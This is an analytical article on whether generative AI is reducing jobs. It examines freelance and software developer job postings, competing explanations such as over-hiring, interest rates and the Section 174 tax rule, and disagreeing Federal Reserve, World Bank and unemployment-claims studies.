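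Comparing companies that introduced chatbots at different times would give better evidence. If AI is the cause, employment should fall first at the companies that adopted it first, and more among agents who answer written messages than among those who handle complicated complaints by phone. Studies of young workers' payroll records also include customer service, and they can at least distinguish new recruits from experienced staff.

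### Why radiologists are different

Writing product descriptions and answering customer calls require no licence, whereas a radiologist has to sign a radiology report. The freelance studies provide little evidence about licensed work because Demirci and colleagues excluded legal and accounting postings, some of which require a qualified lawyer or accountant. The 21 percent fall in postings they found therefore applies to work for which clients were free to use AI instead.

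The jobs also differ in how varied their tasks are. A freelance posting for a blog article disappears once ChatGPT can write an acceptable one. A call-centre agent deals with lost parcels, billing errors and angry customers, so a chatbot that handles only lost parcels still leaves the agent with the billing errors and angry customers. Radiologists' work is even more varied, and they have a growing number of scans to read.

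The consequences of mistakes may matter most. A client who dislikes ChatGPT's "about us" page can see what is wrong and rewrite it in half an hour, but a client who buys a Japanese translation usually can't read it, and a mistake in a contract or a medical leaflet can be very expensive. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, quoted on the blog Chemjobber (2023), found that clients in law and medicine were still willing to pay extra for human translators for this reason. When a call-centre chatbot fails, the caller loses time and the company risks only losing a customer, so companies may accept more errors than their customers would like. After an error in radiology, the patient may die and the hospital may have to pay damages.

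When a person has to check a machine's work, a licence affects who gains. Lee describes a fast-growing translation service in which a computer writes the first draft and a translator corrects it, at a price about 40 percent lower. Radiologists who use AI also check a machine's output, but a hospital can't give that job to a lower-paid worker who has no medical licence, and radiologists' pay has gone up.

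## The fall and recovery of software developer postings

People use AI more for programming than for any other occupation's work, according to Anthropic's records, so developers should be among the first employees to lose work if AI is replacing skilled staff. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, clients on one freelance platform were advertising about a fifth fewer software jobs relative to other work. Employers' adverts for software developers fell much further, but they started falling earlier and have partly recovered since 2025.

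### From boom to bust, and part of the way back

The figures below come from Indeed's index of software development postings. Some are from FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, a copy kept by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and the rest are from Boot.dev's *Learning to Code in 2026*. Boot.dev sells programming courses and admits that it benefits from optimism about developers' jobs, but its figures here come from Indeed's public data.

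| Date | Software postings (1 February 2020 = 100) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 (peak) | 233.8 | Boot.dev |
| 7 February 2025 | 66.0 | FRED |
| 17 May 2025 (low) | 61.1 | Boot.dev |
| 5 December 2025 | 67.4 | FRED |
| 27 February 2026 | 71.0 | FRED |
| 1 May 2026 | 72.1 | FRED |
| October 2026 (average) | 79.4 | Boot.dev |
| Mid-November 2026 | 81.6 | Boot.dev |

Software developer postings fell by 74 percent from their peak to their low, which was slightly below the level in the worst week of the pandemic. They have since risen by a third, recovering only 12 percent of the decline. The index for all postings averaged 103.9 in October 2026.

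Software postings fell 34 percent between February 2020 and February 2025, compared with 19 percent for marketing, 8 percent for sales and 7 percent for banking and finance, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025). Of the other fields, only banking had boomed nearly as much as software.

Indeed Hiring Lab's *The US Tech Hiring Freeze Continues* (2025) examines a wider group of technology jobs that includes data scientists and help-desk staff. Nearly half of the net fall in postings for these jobs between the peak and July 2025 came before ChatGPT's release. The equivalent share for official vacancies across the whole economy, measured to December 2025, was 29 percent. The technology slump therefore seems to have started faster than the general one, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if ChatGPT were its main cause.

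AI could still have reduced demand gradually as companies learned to use it. If so, technology postings should have kept falling relative to postings for jobs that generative AI can hardly do, such as nursing and construction. They did until late 2023, but Indeed Hiring Lab found that the ratio between the two then held fairly steady until mid-2025, apart from a small dip early that year. A steady ratio rules out a large additional loss to AI in those 18 months, unless something else was raising demand for technology workers at the same time, in which case AI may have prevented a rebound.

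Local differences also suggest that the wider economy contributed to the fall in technology postings. In early 2025, these postings were 28 percent below their pre-pandemic level in Austin, where other postings were up 11 percent, and 51 percent below it in Boston, where other postings were down 8 percent.

### The rebound since Claude Code

Anthropic launched Claude Code, a coding agent that writes, runs and corrects software from instructions in plain language, on 24 February 2025. Indeed Hiring Lab reports that by June 2026, US software postings had risen almost 15 percent since the launch, while all postings had fallen 7 percent. It calls the timing a coincidence that "cannot be ignored" but warns that correlation isn't causation.

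The 15 percent rise depends on the starting date, because software postings were falling quickly in February 2025 and kept falling for almost three months after Claude Code launched. The rise to June 2026 is about 10 percent if measured from 7 February 2025 and about 19 percent if measured from the low in May 2025. About 70 percent of the gain between that low and November 2026 came after 5 December 2025, more than nine months after the launch. Companies may have needed those months to learn to use coding agents, but the delay means the rise could have other causes.

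Software postings at first recovered while overall postings fell, by 5.9 percent in the year to 23 January 2026 (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026). Even within technology, postings for data and analytics jobs fell 13 percent in the year to October 2025, CIO Dive reported. By the autumn of 2026 the recovery was much broader. Gioino (2026), in *Economic expansions don’t die of old age; they’re murdered*, reports that Indeed's index of all postings rose year on year in September for the first time since 2022, led by software, banking and engineering. Official vacancies, which ABC News put at 7.7 million in October, had also risen since the previous December. The latest gains in software are therefore weaker evidence than those of early 2026 that coding agents had a distinct effect on software postings.

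Indeed Hiring Lab also found that, between May 2022 and May 2026, postings fell most in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. Between May 2025 and May 2026, postings generally rebounded most in those same occupations. Indeed's researchers suggest that AI's effect may be changing from destroying jobs to creating them.

A simpler explanation is that postings in exposed occupations swing more in both directions. Those that fall furthest have the most room to rebound, whatever caused the fall. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that postings in exposed occupations also fell more sharply in early 2020, a drop that generative AI did not cause. Indeed's comparison does not control for such differences.

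### Four causes and their dates

| Possible cause | When it began | When it eased or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic over-hiring | Hiring boom from late 2020 to early 2022 | When companies had as few developers as they wanted, at no fixed date |
| Interest rates | Increases from March 2022 | Cuts from September 2024, but increases again in 2026 |
| Section 174 tax rule | Tax years from 2022 | Reversed for domestic work in July 2025 |
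| AI coding tools | GitHub Copilot on general sale in June 2022, ChatGPT in November 2022 | Coding agents such as Claude Code from February 2025 |

Over-hiring can explain much of the fall and recovery, because postings depend on changes in the number of developers a company wants. Suppose a company has 100 developers and a tenth of them leave each year. It posts 10 jobs a year to replace them. In the boom it decides to grow to 120, so it posts 30. The next year it decides 114 is enough. Twelve people leave, so it posts only 6 jobs. If it then stays at 114, it posts about 11 jobs a year to replace the people who leave.

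Postings in this example rise from 10 to 30, then fall by 80 percent to 6, although the company cuts its staff by only 5 percent. They then nearly double to 11 without the company growing. Employment figures fit this pattern. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, the number of Americans in computing and mathematical jobs fell by 2 percent in 2024 but was still 19 percent higher than in 2019. Over-hiring therefore predicts both the fall and a recovery. But this explanation fits almost any recovery date, because nobody knows how many surplus developers companies thought they had.

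Interest rates could also explain both the fall and the recovery. Software companies often spend heavily for years before a product earns much, so they suffer when borrowing is expensive and investors are cautious. Postings reached their low eight months after the Federal Reserve's first cut, which is a reasonable delay. But cheaper borrowing should have helped other employers too, and postings in general were still falling as software recovered, so software would have to respond to rate cuts much more strongly than most fields. The Federal Reserve had raised rates again by November 2026, so a renewed fall in software postings over the next year would support this explanation.

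### The tax on developers' salaries

Many people in the software industry blame Section 174 of the US tax code for the fall in postings. Before 2022, a company could deduct the full cost of developing software from its taxable income in the year it spent the money. From 2022, a law passed in 2017 required companies to spread the deduction over five years for work done in the United States and 15 years for work done abroad. The first year counted as half a year, so a company could deduct only 10 percent of its domestic costs that year.

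Take an invented company with $1 million in sales and $1 million in developers' wages, and no other costs. It makes no profit, and in 2021 it owed no federal income tax. In 2022 it could deduct only $100,000 of the wages, and at the 21 percent corporate rate it owed

($1,000,000 − $100,000) × 0.21 = $189,000.

A small company without savings might well have cancelled its hiring plans to pay that bill. But if its sales and wages stayed the same, the bill would shrink every year as deductions from earlier years added up, to $147,000 in 2023 and $105,000 in 2024.

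The rule costs much less for a company that can borrow easily, because it only delays deductions. At an interest rate of 8 percent, deducting $100,000 over five years is worth about as much as deducting $83,000 at once. The company loses the tax saving on the other $17,000, or about $3,600. That makes a developer 3.6 percent more expensive, far too little to explain a 74 percent fall in postings. The rule would hardly have changed the cost of a single hire for Google or a large bank, though start-ups short of cash may have cut back sharply.

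The timing of the tax change only partly matches the slump. Companies had known about the change for four years, yet they doubled their postings just before it took effect, perhaps because many expected Congress to cancel it. They filed their first full-year tax returns under the rule in 2023, so the change may have done more to deepen the slump than to start it.

In July 2025 a new law again let companies deduct domestic research costs immediately, starting with the 2025 tax year, but kept the 15-year rule for foreign research. Postings had reached their lowest point seven weeks earlier. But most of the rise came after companies had time to include the tax savings in their 2026 budgets, so the law may well have helped.

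American tax law can't fully explain the recovery, because software postings have recovered in other countries too. Indeed Hiring Lab found that software's share of all postings had risen since January 2025 in all the large developed economies it analysed except Germany and France. American tax law gives a British bank no reason to advertise for more developers, and it still penalises American companies for developing software in Britain.

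### Whether AI tools could explain both

AI coding tools can't have caused the first part of the fall. Postings peaked in early 2022, before Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, went on general sale that June. It could finish a line or a short function but couldn't take over a developer's job.

For AI to explain both the later fall and the recovery, its effect must have changed direction, with early, unreliable tools reducing demand for developers and far better ones increasing it. A chatbot that makes each developer somewhat faster may lead a company to hire fewer of them, while an agent that makes software very cheap may lead it to start projects it could never have afforded. Demand for radiology rose in a similar way when digital images replaced film. But this explanation was devised after the recovery and still needs to be tested. If it is right, companies that adopted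 coding agents first should have had the fastest growth in software postings afterward.

AI investment can also create developer jobs, even if AI tools remove others, because someone has to build AI products and connect them to companies' existing systems. Indeed Hiring Lab found that jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37 percent of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026. Even during the slump, postings for machine learning engineers were 59 percent above their early-2020 level, while those for software engineers were 49 percent below it.

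The 37 percent probably includes some relabelling, because an employer can rename a software engineer an "AI engineer" without creating a job. Counting every advert that mentions AI would measure job creation even less well, since many of them may only require applicants to be able to use a coding assistant. More than 47 percent of software postings mentioned AI by the spring of 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

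Jobs created by AI investment may not last. Indeed Hiring Lab found that almost 90 percent of AI-related postings in 2025 came from 1 percent of hiring companies, so decisions at a few large employers could reverse much of the growth. The same investment can also lead companies to cut other jobs. Daniel Zhao, chief economist at the job site Glassdoor, told Gioino that many layoffs blamed on AI actually happen because companies are moving money between departments.

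A rising total therefore doesn't prove that AI has been harmless. Suppose that without AI, lower interest rates and the end of the over-hiring slump would have lifted the software index from 61 to 90. If AI investment added 10 points and coding tools removed 18, the index would stand at 82, about where it is now. Postings would have risen by a third even though AI had, on balance, reduced them. Different invented numbers could produce the same index with AI responsible for the entire recovery.

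### Senior jobs and junior jobs

Postings for experienced developers may have grown only about as fast as software postings overall between May 2025 and May 2026. Senior roles made up 71 percent of the increase, which Indeed Hiring Lab takes as a sign that the rebound is concentrated among experienced developers. But senior roles also accounted for 69.3 percent of all software postings in the first quarter of 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). The two shares are comparable only if they use the same definition of senior.

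The shift toward senior jobs is clearer over the longer term. Between 2019 and 2025, the senior share of all technology postings rose by 9 percentage points, while the mid-level share fell by 7.7 points and the entry-level share by just over one. Indeed's *2025 Tech Talent Report* (2025) similarly put postings for senior and managerial technology jobs 19 percent below their pre-pandemic level, compared with 34 percent for standard and junior titles. AI could have caused this shift by doing the simple coding that companies used to give to beginners. Employers can also demand more experience when many developers are looking for work.

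Even a rebound spread this evenly can hide a fall in junior jobs, because only 4.5 percent of software postings were entry-level in early 2026. The following table shows an invented city where total postings rise by 15 percent and senior roles account for 71 percent of the increase.

| Software postings | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 690 | 797 | +107 |
| Mid-level | 265 | 317 | +52 |
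| Entry-level | 45 | 36 | −9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,150 | +150 |

Entry-level postings fall by 20 percent in this example, but a graduate who saw only the total would think the market had improved. Real postings for mid-level and entry-level software jobs could have followed this pattern, or both could have grown.

Indeed's labels are also too rough to measure small changes in junior jobs. Software assigns each advert to one level based on its duties and the training it requires, and about 95 percent of the labels were right in manual checks. The error rate of about 5 percent is slightly higher than the entry-level share of software postings. An advert can also move to a higher level when a company adds a qualification to it, even if the work stays the same.

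### More openings but fewer hires

Other data raise doubts about how much the recovery in postings has helped developers. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) uses a count of openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide. Their engineering openings grew by 29 percent in 2024 and 15 percent in 2025, but by only 2.5 percent in the latest year, and were lower in November 2026 than in March.

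Developer openings at technology companies began to recover well over a year before Indeed's software index did, and they stalled while the index was rising fastest. The two may differ because Indeed's index covers American employers of every kind. Banks, manufacturers and retailers may have kept cutting developer jobs after technology companies stopped, and may now account for much of the rebound. If so, the growth at technology companies in 2024 came too early for coding agents to have caused it.

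Hiring has been weaker than either count of openings. American companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, less than half the 2022 peak of 239,000. Hiring has fallen every year since that peak. Rachitsky thinks good engineers have become harder to hire. Companies may also be advertising jobs they are in no hurry to fill, as employers did in Wiles and Horton's experiment when AI wrote the first draft of the advert. The hiring figures come from tracking individual careers, so late reports of new jobs could make the latest year look worse than it was.

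LinkedIn's figures, which Boot.dev reproduces, show a milder decline for experienced developers. In December 2025 the hiring rate for all software engineers was 7 percent below its 2016 average, close to the 6 percent shortfall for all American workers. The rate for entry-level software engineers was 22 percent below, and it had not risen during the small upturn at the end of the year.

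## Two Federal Reserve studies of job postings that disagree

Job postings for software developers can't settle whether AI reduces hiring, because too many things affected developers at once. In 2026, two regional Federal Reserve banks instead studied postings across all occupations. Both used Lightcast's postings and scored occupations for AI exposure with data on how people use Anthropic's Claude. The New York bank found little sign of a separate AI effect on postings, while the Dallas bank found a decline that grew over time.

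### New York's quarterly comparison

In May 2026 Richard Audoly, Miles Guerin and Giorgio Topa of the New York Fed put occupations with an exposure score of at least 0.2 in one group and all others in a second group. They then compared the two groups' postings in every quarter from 2018 to 2025. Written as an equation, an event study of this kind is

ln V(o,t) = a(o) + b(t) + Σ β(k) × H(o) × D(k,t) + e(o,t).

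The sum runs over every quarter k except the third quarter of 2022, the last one before ChatGPT's release. The terms are:

- V(o,t) is the number of postings for occupation o in quarter t. Taking its natural logarithm, ln, turns the comparison into one of percentage changes.
- a(o) is the occupation's fixed effect, its usual level of postings. Employers always advertise for more nurses than actuaries, and this term removes that difference.
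- b(t) is the quarter's fixed effect. It removes anything that moves all occupations together, such as a recession.
- H(o) is 1 for a high-exposure occupation and 0 for any other.
- D(k,t) is 1 when quarter t is quarter k, and 0 otherwise.
- β(k) is the result. It measures how much the gap between the two groups in quarter k differs from the gap in the third quarter of 2022.
- e(o,t) is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

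A β of −0.10 means that exposed postings were 9.5 percent lower that quarter than if they had kept pace with other postings since the third quarter of 2022, because e^(−0.10) = 0.905. β is zero by construction in the third quarter of 2022, the base quarter.

If AI had reduced demand for exposed workers, job postings in exposed occupations should have kept pace with those in other occupations until late 2022, then fallen behind, and probably kept falling further behind as more companies adopted AI. Audoly and colleagues instead found that exposed occupations were already falling behind before 2022, that the decline did not clearly speed up after ChatGPT's release, and that the gap stopped widening after 2023. They conclude that AI may be contributing to weak hiring but is not the main cause.

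A decline that began before 2022 is also too early to have been caused by the Federal Reserve's first rate rise in March of that year. But β measures the gap between exposed jobs and the comparison group, so it can fall because postings in the comparison group grow. Restaurants and hospitals were short of staff when the economy reopened in 2021, and a surge in their adverts would lower β even if adverts for exposed jobs did not fall.

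The New York Fed also compared junior with senior postings within high-exposure occupations. If companies were giving beginners' work to AI, junior postings should have fallen relative to senior ones after 2022, but the difference between them fluctuated without a trend. A junior job can be counted as senior if the employer starts asking for more experience. That would make junior postings appear to fall, so it can't easily explain why they didn't fall relative to senior ones.

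### How the base date changes the answer

An invented example shows how much the measured decline depends on the starting date. Exposed postings fall from 120 to 100 in the year before ChatGPT's release and to 90 in the year after, while other postings stay at 100.

| Quarter | Exposed postings | Other postings | Gap, with Q3 2022 as base | Gap, with Q3 2021 as base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2021 | 120 | 100 | +20% | 0 |
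| Q3 2022 | 100 | 100 | 0 | −17% |
| Q3 2023 | 90 | 100 | −10% | −25% |

Exposed postings end 10 percent down with the later base and 25 percent down with the earlier one. A simple difference-in-differences that compares 2023 with the average of the two earlier dates gives a fall of about 18 percent. All three calculations are correct. A chart of the whole event study would have the same shape with either base and would show the earlier fall, which a single figure for "the change since ChatGPT" would hide.

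The choice of base doesn't determine how much of the fall AI caused. For that, a researcher has to assume what exposed postings would have done in the last year without AI:

| Exposed postings without AI | Level in Q3 2023 | Implied effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fall by another 20 | 80 | +12.5% |
| Fall half as fast | 90 | none |
| Stop falling | 100 | −10% |
| Recover half of their loss | 110 | −18% |

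The usual event study estimates the effect from the third row. If the earlier cause was fading but still had some effect, the second row is more accurate and AI had no effect. If postings had fallen too far in 2022 and were about to recover, AI reduced them by more than the event study shows.

### Dallas's comparison within industries

In *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas in September, Dodini and Smith (2026) compared occupations in the same industry. They used a score for the share of each occupation's tasks that AI can automate, rather than dividing occupations into two groups.

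An occupation's postings were down 5 percent by the end of 2023 and about 8 percent by early 2025, relative to other occupations in its industry, for each additional 10 percentage points of its tasks that AI could automate. This amounts to replacing H(o) in the equation with the score itself and giving each industry its own quarterly effect instead of one b(t) for the whole economy.

Another invented example shows why industries matter. Exposed occupations have 80 postings at technology companies and 20 at hospitals, while other occupations have 20 at technology companies and 80 at hospitals. Interest rates rise, and technology companies cut postings by 30 percent in every occupation, while hospitals cut none. Exposed postings fall from 100 to 76 (56 + 20), and other postings fall from 100 to 94 (14 + 80). Comparing the two groups across the whole economy gives an 18-point gap, but comparing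 them within each industry correctly gives no gap, because neither industry treated exposed occupations differently.

Comparing within industries doesn't help if employers cut particular occupations for reasons other than AI. A bank that hired too many programmers in 2021 would advertise for fewer of them in 2023 while still replacing its branch staff. Because programmers have a higher AI exposure score than branch staff, the bank's correction would look like automation.

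Dodini and Smith also followed a fixed set of surviving firms and found similar falls, so postings didn't fall only because companies with many automatable jobs went out of business. Over-hiring could still explain the falls, since the bank in the example survived. Their result was similar for the whole country, so conditions specific to Texas can't explain why their conclusion differs from the New York Fed's.

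They estimate that automation reduced total Texas postings by 1.8 percent in 2024 and 2.6 percent in 2025. The larger reduction in 2025 is consistent with growing AI use. In a Dallas Fed survey in May 2026, two-thirds of Texas firms reported using AI, up from 40 percent two years earlier. But the estimates for total postings depend on an assumption about occupations with no automatable tasks, because the comparison measures only differences between occupations. If some postings shifted to those occupations, total postings fell by less than estimated.

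The percentages for 2023 and 2025 cover the period after ChatGPT's release, so on their own they can't show whether automatable occupations were already falling behind others in their industries in early 2022. If they were, part of the 8 percent continues that earlier trend.

### Two scores from the same company

The studies may differ most in how they score exposure. The New York Fed's description matches Anthropic's observed exposure, which gives half weight to tasks that users share with Claude. By that measure, medical record specialists score 67 percent and are the fourth most exposed occupation, according to a list published by CBS News. Dodini and Smith put the automatable share for medical records technicians, apparently much the same job, at nearly 5 percent.

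Leaving out the tasks that people share with Claude can't fully explain such a difference. A score of 0.67 is the share of working time on automated tasks plus half the share on collaborative ones. The two shares can't add up to more than 1, so the automated share must be at least 0.34 (0.34 + 0.66 / 2 = 0.67), and a score that ignored collaborative tasks would still be at least 34 percent. The Dallas score must also differ in some other way, perhaps by using different months of Claude's records or by requiring more use before a task counts.

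Dallas's totals also suggest that its exposure scores are much lower than New York's. If 10 points of exposure reduce an occupation's postings by 8 percent, and total postings fell by 2.6 percent, the average Texas posting has a score of about 3 (2.6 / 8 × 10 = 3.25). Few occupations on such a scale could reach New York's threshold of 20. The two banks probably rank occupations differently, and medical records clerks would be in New York's exposed group but only slightly exposed in Dallas's study.

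Even the New York Fed's score may differ from the one Anthropic published. The New York Fed finds that 40 percent of workers are in jobs with zero exposure, while Anthropic finds 30 percent. The New York Fed also puts fewer than 10 percent of workers and vacancies in occupations that score 0.4 or more.

### Cut-offs, weights and industries

The New York Fed's method uses a 20 percent cut-off, which discards information about how exposed each occupation is. On Anthropic's list, programmers score 75 percent and computer support specialists 47 percent, but the method treats both like an occupation at 20 percent. An occupation at 19 percent goes into the comparison group. If postings fall in proportion to exposure, the difference between the groups will be harder to detect, because the comparison group includes some exposed jobs and the exposed group includes many that are barely exposed.

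Audoly and colleagues got similar results with other cut-offs, so the choice of 0.2 probably doesn't explain their conclusion. With a continuous score, occupations with extreme scores have the most influence on the slope. If the occupations at the top of the Dallas scale are mostly software jobs, the tax rule and over-hiring that depressed software postings would make the slope steeper. Re-estimating the slope without software jobs would show how much they affect it.

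The New York Fed weights each occupation by its vacancies in 2019, so an occupation with few vacancies that year has little effect on the result, and one that boomed in 2021 gets no extra weight. Weights can change a result when large occupations behave differently from small ones, but a World Bank study that also used Lightcast data reached essentially the same result with and without them. The weights are therefore a less likely source of the disagreement than the scores.

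Industry controls could matter more, because they might remove the pre-trend that New York found. If exposed occupations lost postings in 2022 mainly because technology and finance companies were cutting back, that decline would disappear when occupations are compared within industries, and any fall that remained after 2022 would be better evidence of an AI effect. This is the best argument for the Dallas method. But the controls can also hide an AI effect. If AI lets the whole call-centre industry advertise fewer jobs, comparing occupations within it will miss most of the loss.

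We can't tell how much the score and the industry controls each contribute to the disagreement until someone reruns the New York event study with the Dallas versions, changing one at a time.

The disagreement is also smaller than the titles suggest. National vacancies fell by 46 percent between March 2022 and December 2025. Even if AI had cut postings everywhere by the 2.6 percent that Dodini and Smith estimate for Texas, that would explain only a small part of the decline, and Audoly and colleagues allow that AI may have contributed. The New York Fed's method could easily miss an effect of this size, because it uses quarterly figures for two broad groups and the Dallas Fed's estimate grew by only about 3 percent per 10 points of exposure between the end of 2023 and early 2025.

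In a later Dallas Fed publication, *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, Smith (2026) draws the stronger conclusion that generative AI has reduced demand for positions whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people.

### The World Bank's larger estimate

In a World Bank paper, *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, Liu, Wang and Yu (2025) report a much bigger fall. They used 285 million Lightcast postings from the start of 2018 to June 2025 and ranked occupations by how easily an employer could replace the worker, not by how many tasks AI could do. Their substitution score uses six features of a job: communication, responsibility, physical conditions, the seriousness of mistakes, routine and skill. Secretaries and application programmers score high, while dentists and police officers score low.

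They compared occupations above the median score with those below it, and added controls in three steps.

| Controls | Average fall after ChatGPT | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual level of postings and general changes over time | 23% | 16% | 25% | 31% |
| Also changes in each industry in each state | 18% | 12% | 20% | 25% |
| Also changes common to occupations with similar AI exposure | 12% | 6% | 14% | 18% |

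The paper reads its logarithmic estimates directly as percentages, which overstates the larger falls a little. The 31 percent is really about 27.

Together, the controls halve the average estimate. Adding the control for industry lowers it from 23 to 18 percent, which supports the idea that part of any economy-wide gap comes from industries that cut back on all kinds of workers. The last control limits the comparison to occupations in the same tenth of the ranking by exposure to generative AI. It is meant to separate replacement by AI from other changes in jobs where AI is useful.

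With all three sets of controls, the study passes a formal test for pre-trends (p = 0.66), meaning that the quarterly differences before ChatGPT's release could easily be due to chance. Without the exposure control, or with the older index by Felten, Raj and Seamans in its place, postings in the more replaceable occupations were already falling before the release. Liu and colleagues take this as proof that their preferred control is necessary. They may be right, and an updated version of their exposure score gave a similar result, with slightly smaller falls. But passing the test depends on controlling for exposure to generative AI in particular, and without such a control their data resemble New York's.

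The choice of groups raises another doubt, because a job can score as easy to replace even though a chatbot can't do it. The paper lists building cleaners and weaving-machine operators among jobs with low AI exposure and high substitution scores. Since the method compares occupations with similar exposure, it compares cleaners with dentists and police officers. If adverts for cleaners fall behind adverts for dentists, the method counts that as AI displacement. If AI were the cause, the falls should be concentrated among occupations with high exposure.

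When Liu and colleagues split the score into its six parts, physical conditions, responsibility, the seriousness of mistakes, and routine gave the strongest results. The result for communication was weak and mostly statistically insignificant, although early users of ChatGPT often used it to write messages. Jobs without demanding physical conditions are often office jobs, and higher interest rates or the retreat from remote work may also have hurt these jobs more.

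The paper includes a placebo test, in which the researchers randomly assigned half of all occupations to a false "replaceable" group 400 times and compared the results with those for the real group. In the first year, 6.5 percent of the random groups showed a fall at least as large as the real estimate. By the third year, none did. Chance therefore doesn't explain the later falls, but the test can't show that AI caused them. The random groups each contain a mixture of office and manual jobs, whereas the real groups differ systematically in that mixture, so anything else that hurt office jobs would also produce a larger fall than in the random groups.

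The first fall also came suspiciously early. Postings in replaceable occupations were down about 5 percent by the first quarter of 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old and, for most of the quarter, companies could not yet build it into their own software. The World Bank economists reply that postings reflect the staff employers expect to need and are easier to cut than existing staff.

### Why the studies differ on junior jobs

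Liu and colleagues found larger falls in what they call entry-level postings, with a fall of 18 percent for those that did not require an advanced degree and 20 percent for those that did not require long experience. The category is broad, since they define long experience as at least six years. More than half of all postings list no experience requirement, and 59 percent list no education requirement.

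This result and New York's finding that junior and senior postings moved together could both be right, even though they seem to conflict, because the two studies compare different things. For example, junior and senior postings in exposed occupations might each fall by 10 percent, while in other occupations junior postings rise by 10 percent and senior postings don't change. The New York study compares the two levels within exposed occupations, so it would find no difference. The World Bank study compares each level with the same level in other occupations, so it would find that junior postings fell by about 18 percent (0.90 / 1.10 = 0.82) and senior postings by 10 percent relative to other occupations.

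In this example, junior postings in the exposed occupations look worse because demand for beginners rose in other occupations, perhaps in hospitals or restaurants. Within the exposed occupations, AI didn't hurt beginners more than experienced staff.

### Counting adverts from employers' own websites

A project by the University of Maryland and LinkUp, a company that sells job-market data, also reports growing demand for beginners. It has collected 155 million adverts since the start of 2018, all from employers' own websites. The project's *New Data Challenges AI Job Loss Narrative* (2026) reports that entry-level jobs made up 12.6 percent of the total in 2025, a larger share than in any of the previous eight years outside the post-pandemic boom. It found no correlation between AI adoption and falling postings.

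LinkUp's *AI Jobs* (2026) adds that total postings peaked at 6,988,023 in the first quarter of 2022, well before ChatGPT's release. Entry-level postings rose by 63 percent, from 326,076 in the first quarter of 2018 to 532,475 in the last quarter of 2025. Most of that increase probably reflects growth in LinkUp's data. If entry-level jobs were about 12 percent of postings in 2018, total postings in the data must have risen by more than half over the same period. Official vacancies were slightly lower at the end of 2025 than just before the pandemic, so employers may have advertised more on their own websites, or LinkUp may have covered more of those sites.

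The entry-level share of all postings is weak evidence of AI's effect on hiring, because it includes postings for cooks and nursing assistants as well as junior programmers. The share could rise even if junior jobs in exposed occupations disappeared.

The project's test of AI adoption is also weak. It compares industries by how many AI jobs they advertise, and AI jobs were only 1.13 percent of postings in 2025. A law firm that gives every employee a chatbot may never advertise an AI job. A fast-growing industry will probably advertise for AI engineers and for everyone else, which would produce a positive correlation even if AI replaced some workers. Zack Mabel, research director at Georgetown University's Center on Education and the Workforce, who was not involved in the project, told The Banner that it was too soon to judge AI's effect and that postings were becoming a less accurate guide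 to hiring.

### Unemployment claims also turned early

Unemployment records avoid that problem because they count people who have lost jobs. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) divided the number of people claiming unemployment insurance by employment in each state and occupational group. They tracked this ratio, which they call unemployment risk, monthly from January 2015 to October 2025.

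Workers in occupations more exposed to AI usually have a lower risk of unemployment. The risk for an occupational group with full exposure would typically be 20 to 80 percent lower than for one with no exposure, though actual exposure scores range from 0.07 for construction to 0.74 for computing and mathematics. This advantage grew in 2020 and 2021, when office staff could work from home. It began to shrink in early 2022 and was gone in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. Risk in the most exposed occupations rose before ChatGPT's release and levelled off in the quarters after it.

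Unemployment risk fell to an unusual low in early 2022 at every level of exposure, and after ChatGPT's release it was generally close to its pre-pandemic level. Some of the early rise was therefore a return to normal. This makes it even less likely that AI caused the turning point, but it also makes early 2022 a poor baseline for measuring how much conditions later worsened.

Anthropic found a similar lack of change after the release using different data, from a monthly government survey of households. Unemployment among workers in the most exposed quarter of jobs rose slightly relative to unemployment among workers in jobs with no exposure, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The method could detect a difference of about one percentage point.

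Frank and colleagues also tested whether interest rates could account for the pattern. When they left interest rates out, they found a large and highly significant rise in unemployment risk among exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. The rise was no longer significant once they let exposed occupations respond differently to interest rates. This shows that a study comparing outcomes before and after November 2022 can easily attribute to AI an effect that something else caused. The test is weaker evidence that AI had no effect, because rates were near zero for much of the time before ChatGPT and high for most of the time since, so a regression can't reliably separate the two effects.

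An earlier kind of AI probably didn't cause the early rise in unemployment risk. GitHub Copilot came out before ChatGPT, but it writes only code, and Frank and colleagues point out that the risk also rose early among office staff, engineers and legal workers, who had little use for it. Employers probably weren't cutting back because they expected AI to improve, either. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment that showed randomly chosen employers evidence of what AI can do. Those employers came to expect more automation of white-collar work but did not change their hiring plans. Few employers are likely to have been planning around chatbots in early 2022, before most people had heard of them.

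Unemployment insurance claims miss many new graduates, who often don't qualify, so Frank and colleagues examined about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. They found that the classes of 2021 and 2022 were entering jobs highly exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier classes even before ChatGPT came out. These graduates were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs, so the weakness was not limited to work that AI can do. Graduates of 2023 and 2024 who went into exposed jobs seemed to have searched longer than their classmates, the reverse of the pattern in earlier classes, but this reversal disappears when the researchers give every class the same 12 months to find work.

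Some of their evidence fits an AI effect. Graduates in more exposed occupations earned noticeably more than their classmates before ChatGPT's release, but that advantage shrank by about 70 percent afterwards. Yet graduates whose courses had covered more AI-exposed skills found work slightly faster after the release, which would be unexpected if AI were making those skills worthless. The differences are small, and students who choose such courses may differ from others in unmeasured ways. Frank is also affiliated with a research institute at Microsoft, which sells AI products.

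### Whether AI could have added to the earlier decline

None of this rules out that AI later worsened a decline that something else had started. Frank and colleagues write that timing alone can't exclude an AI effect in Alaska, California and Washington, where unemployment risk in computing and mathematical jobs increased after ChatGPT's release.

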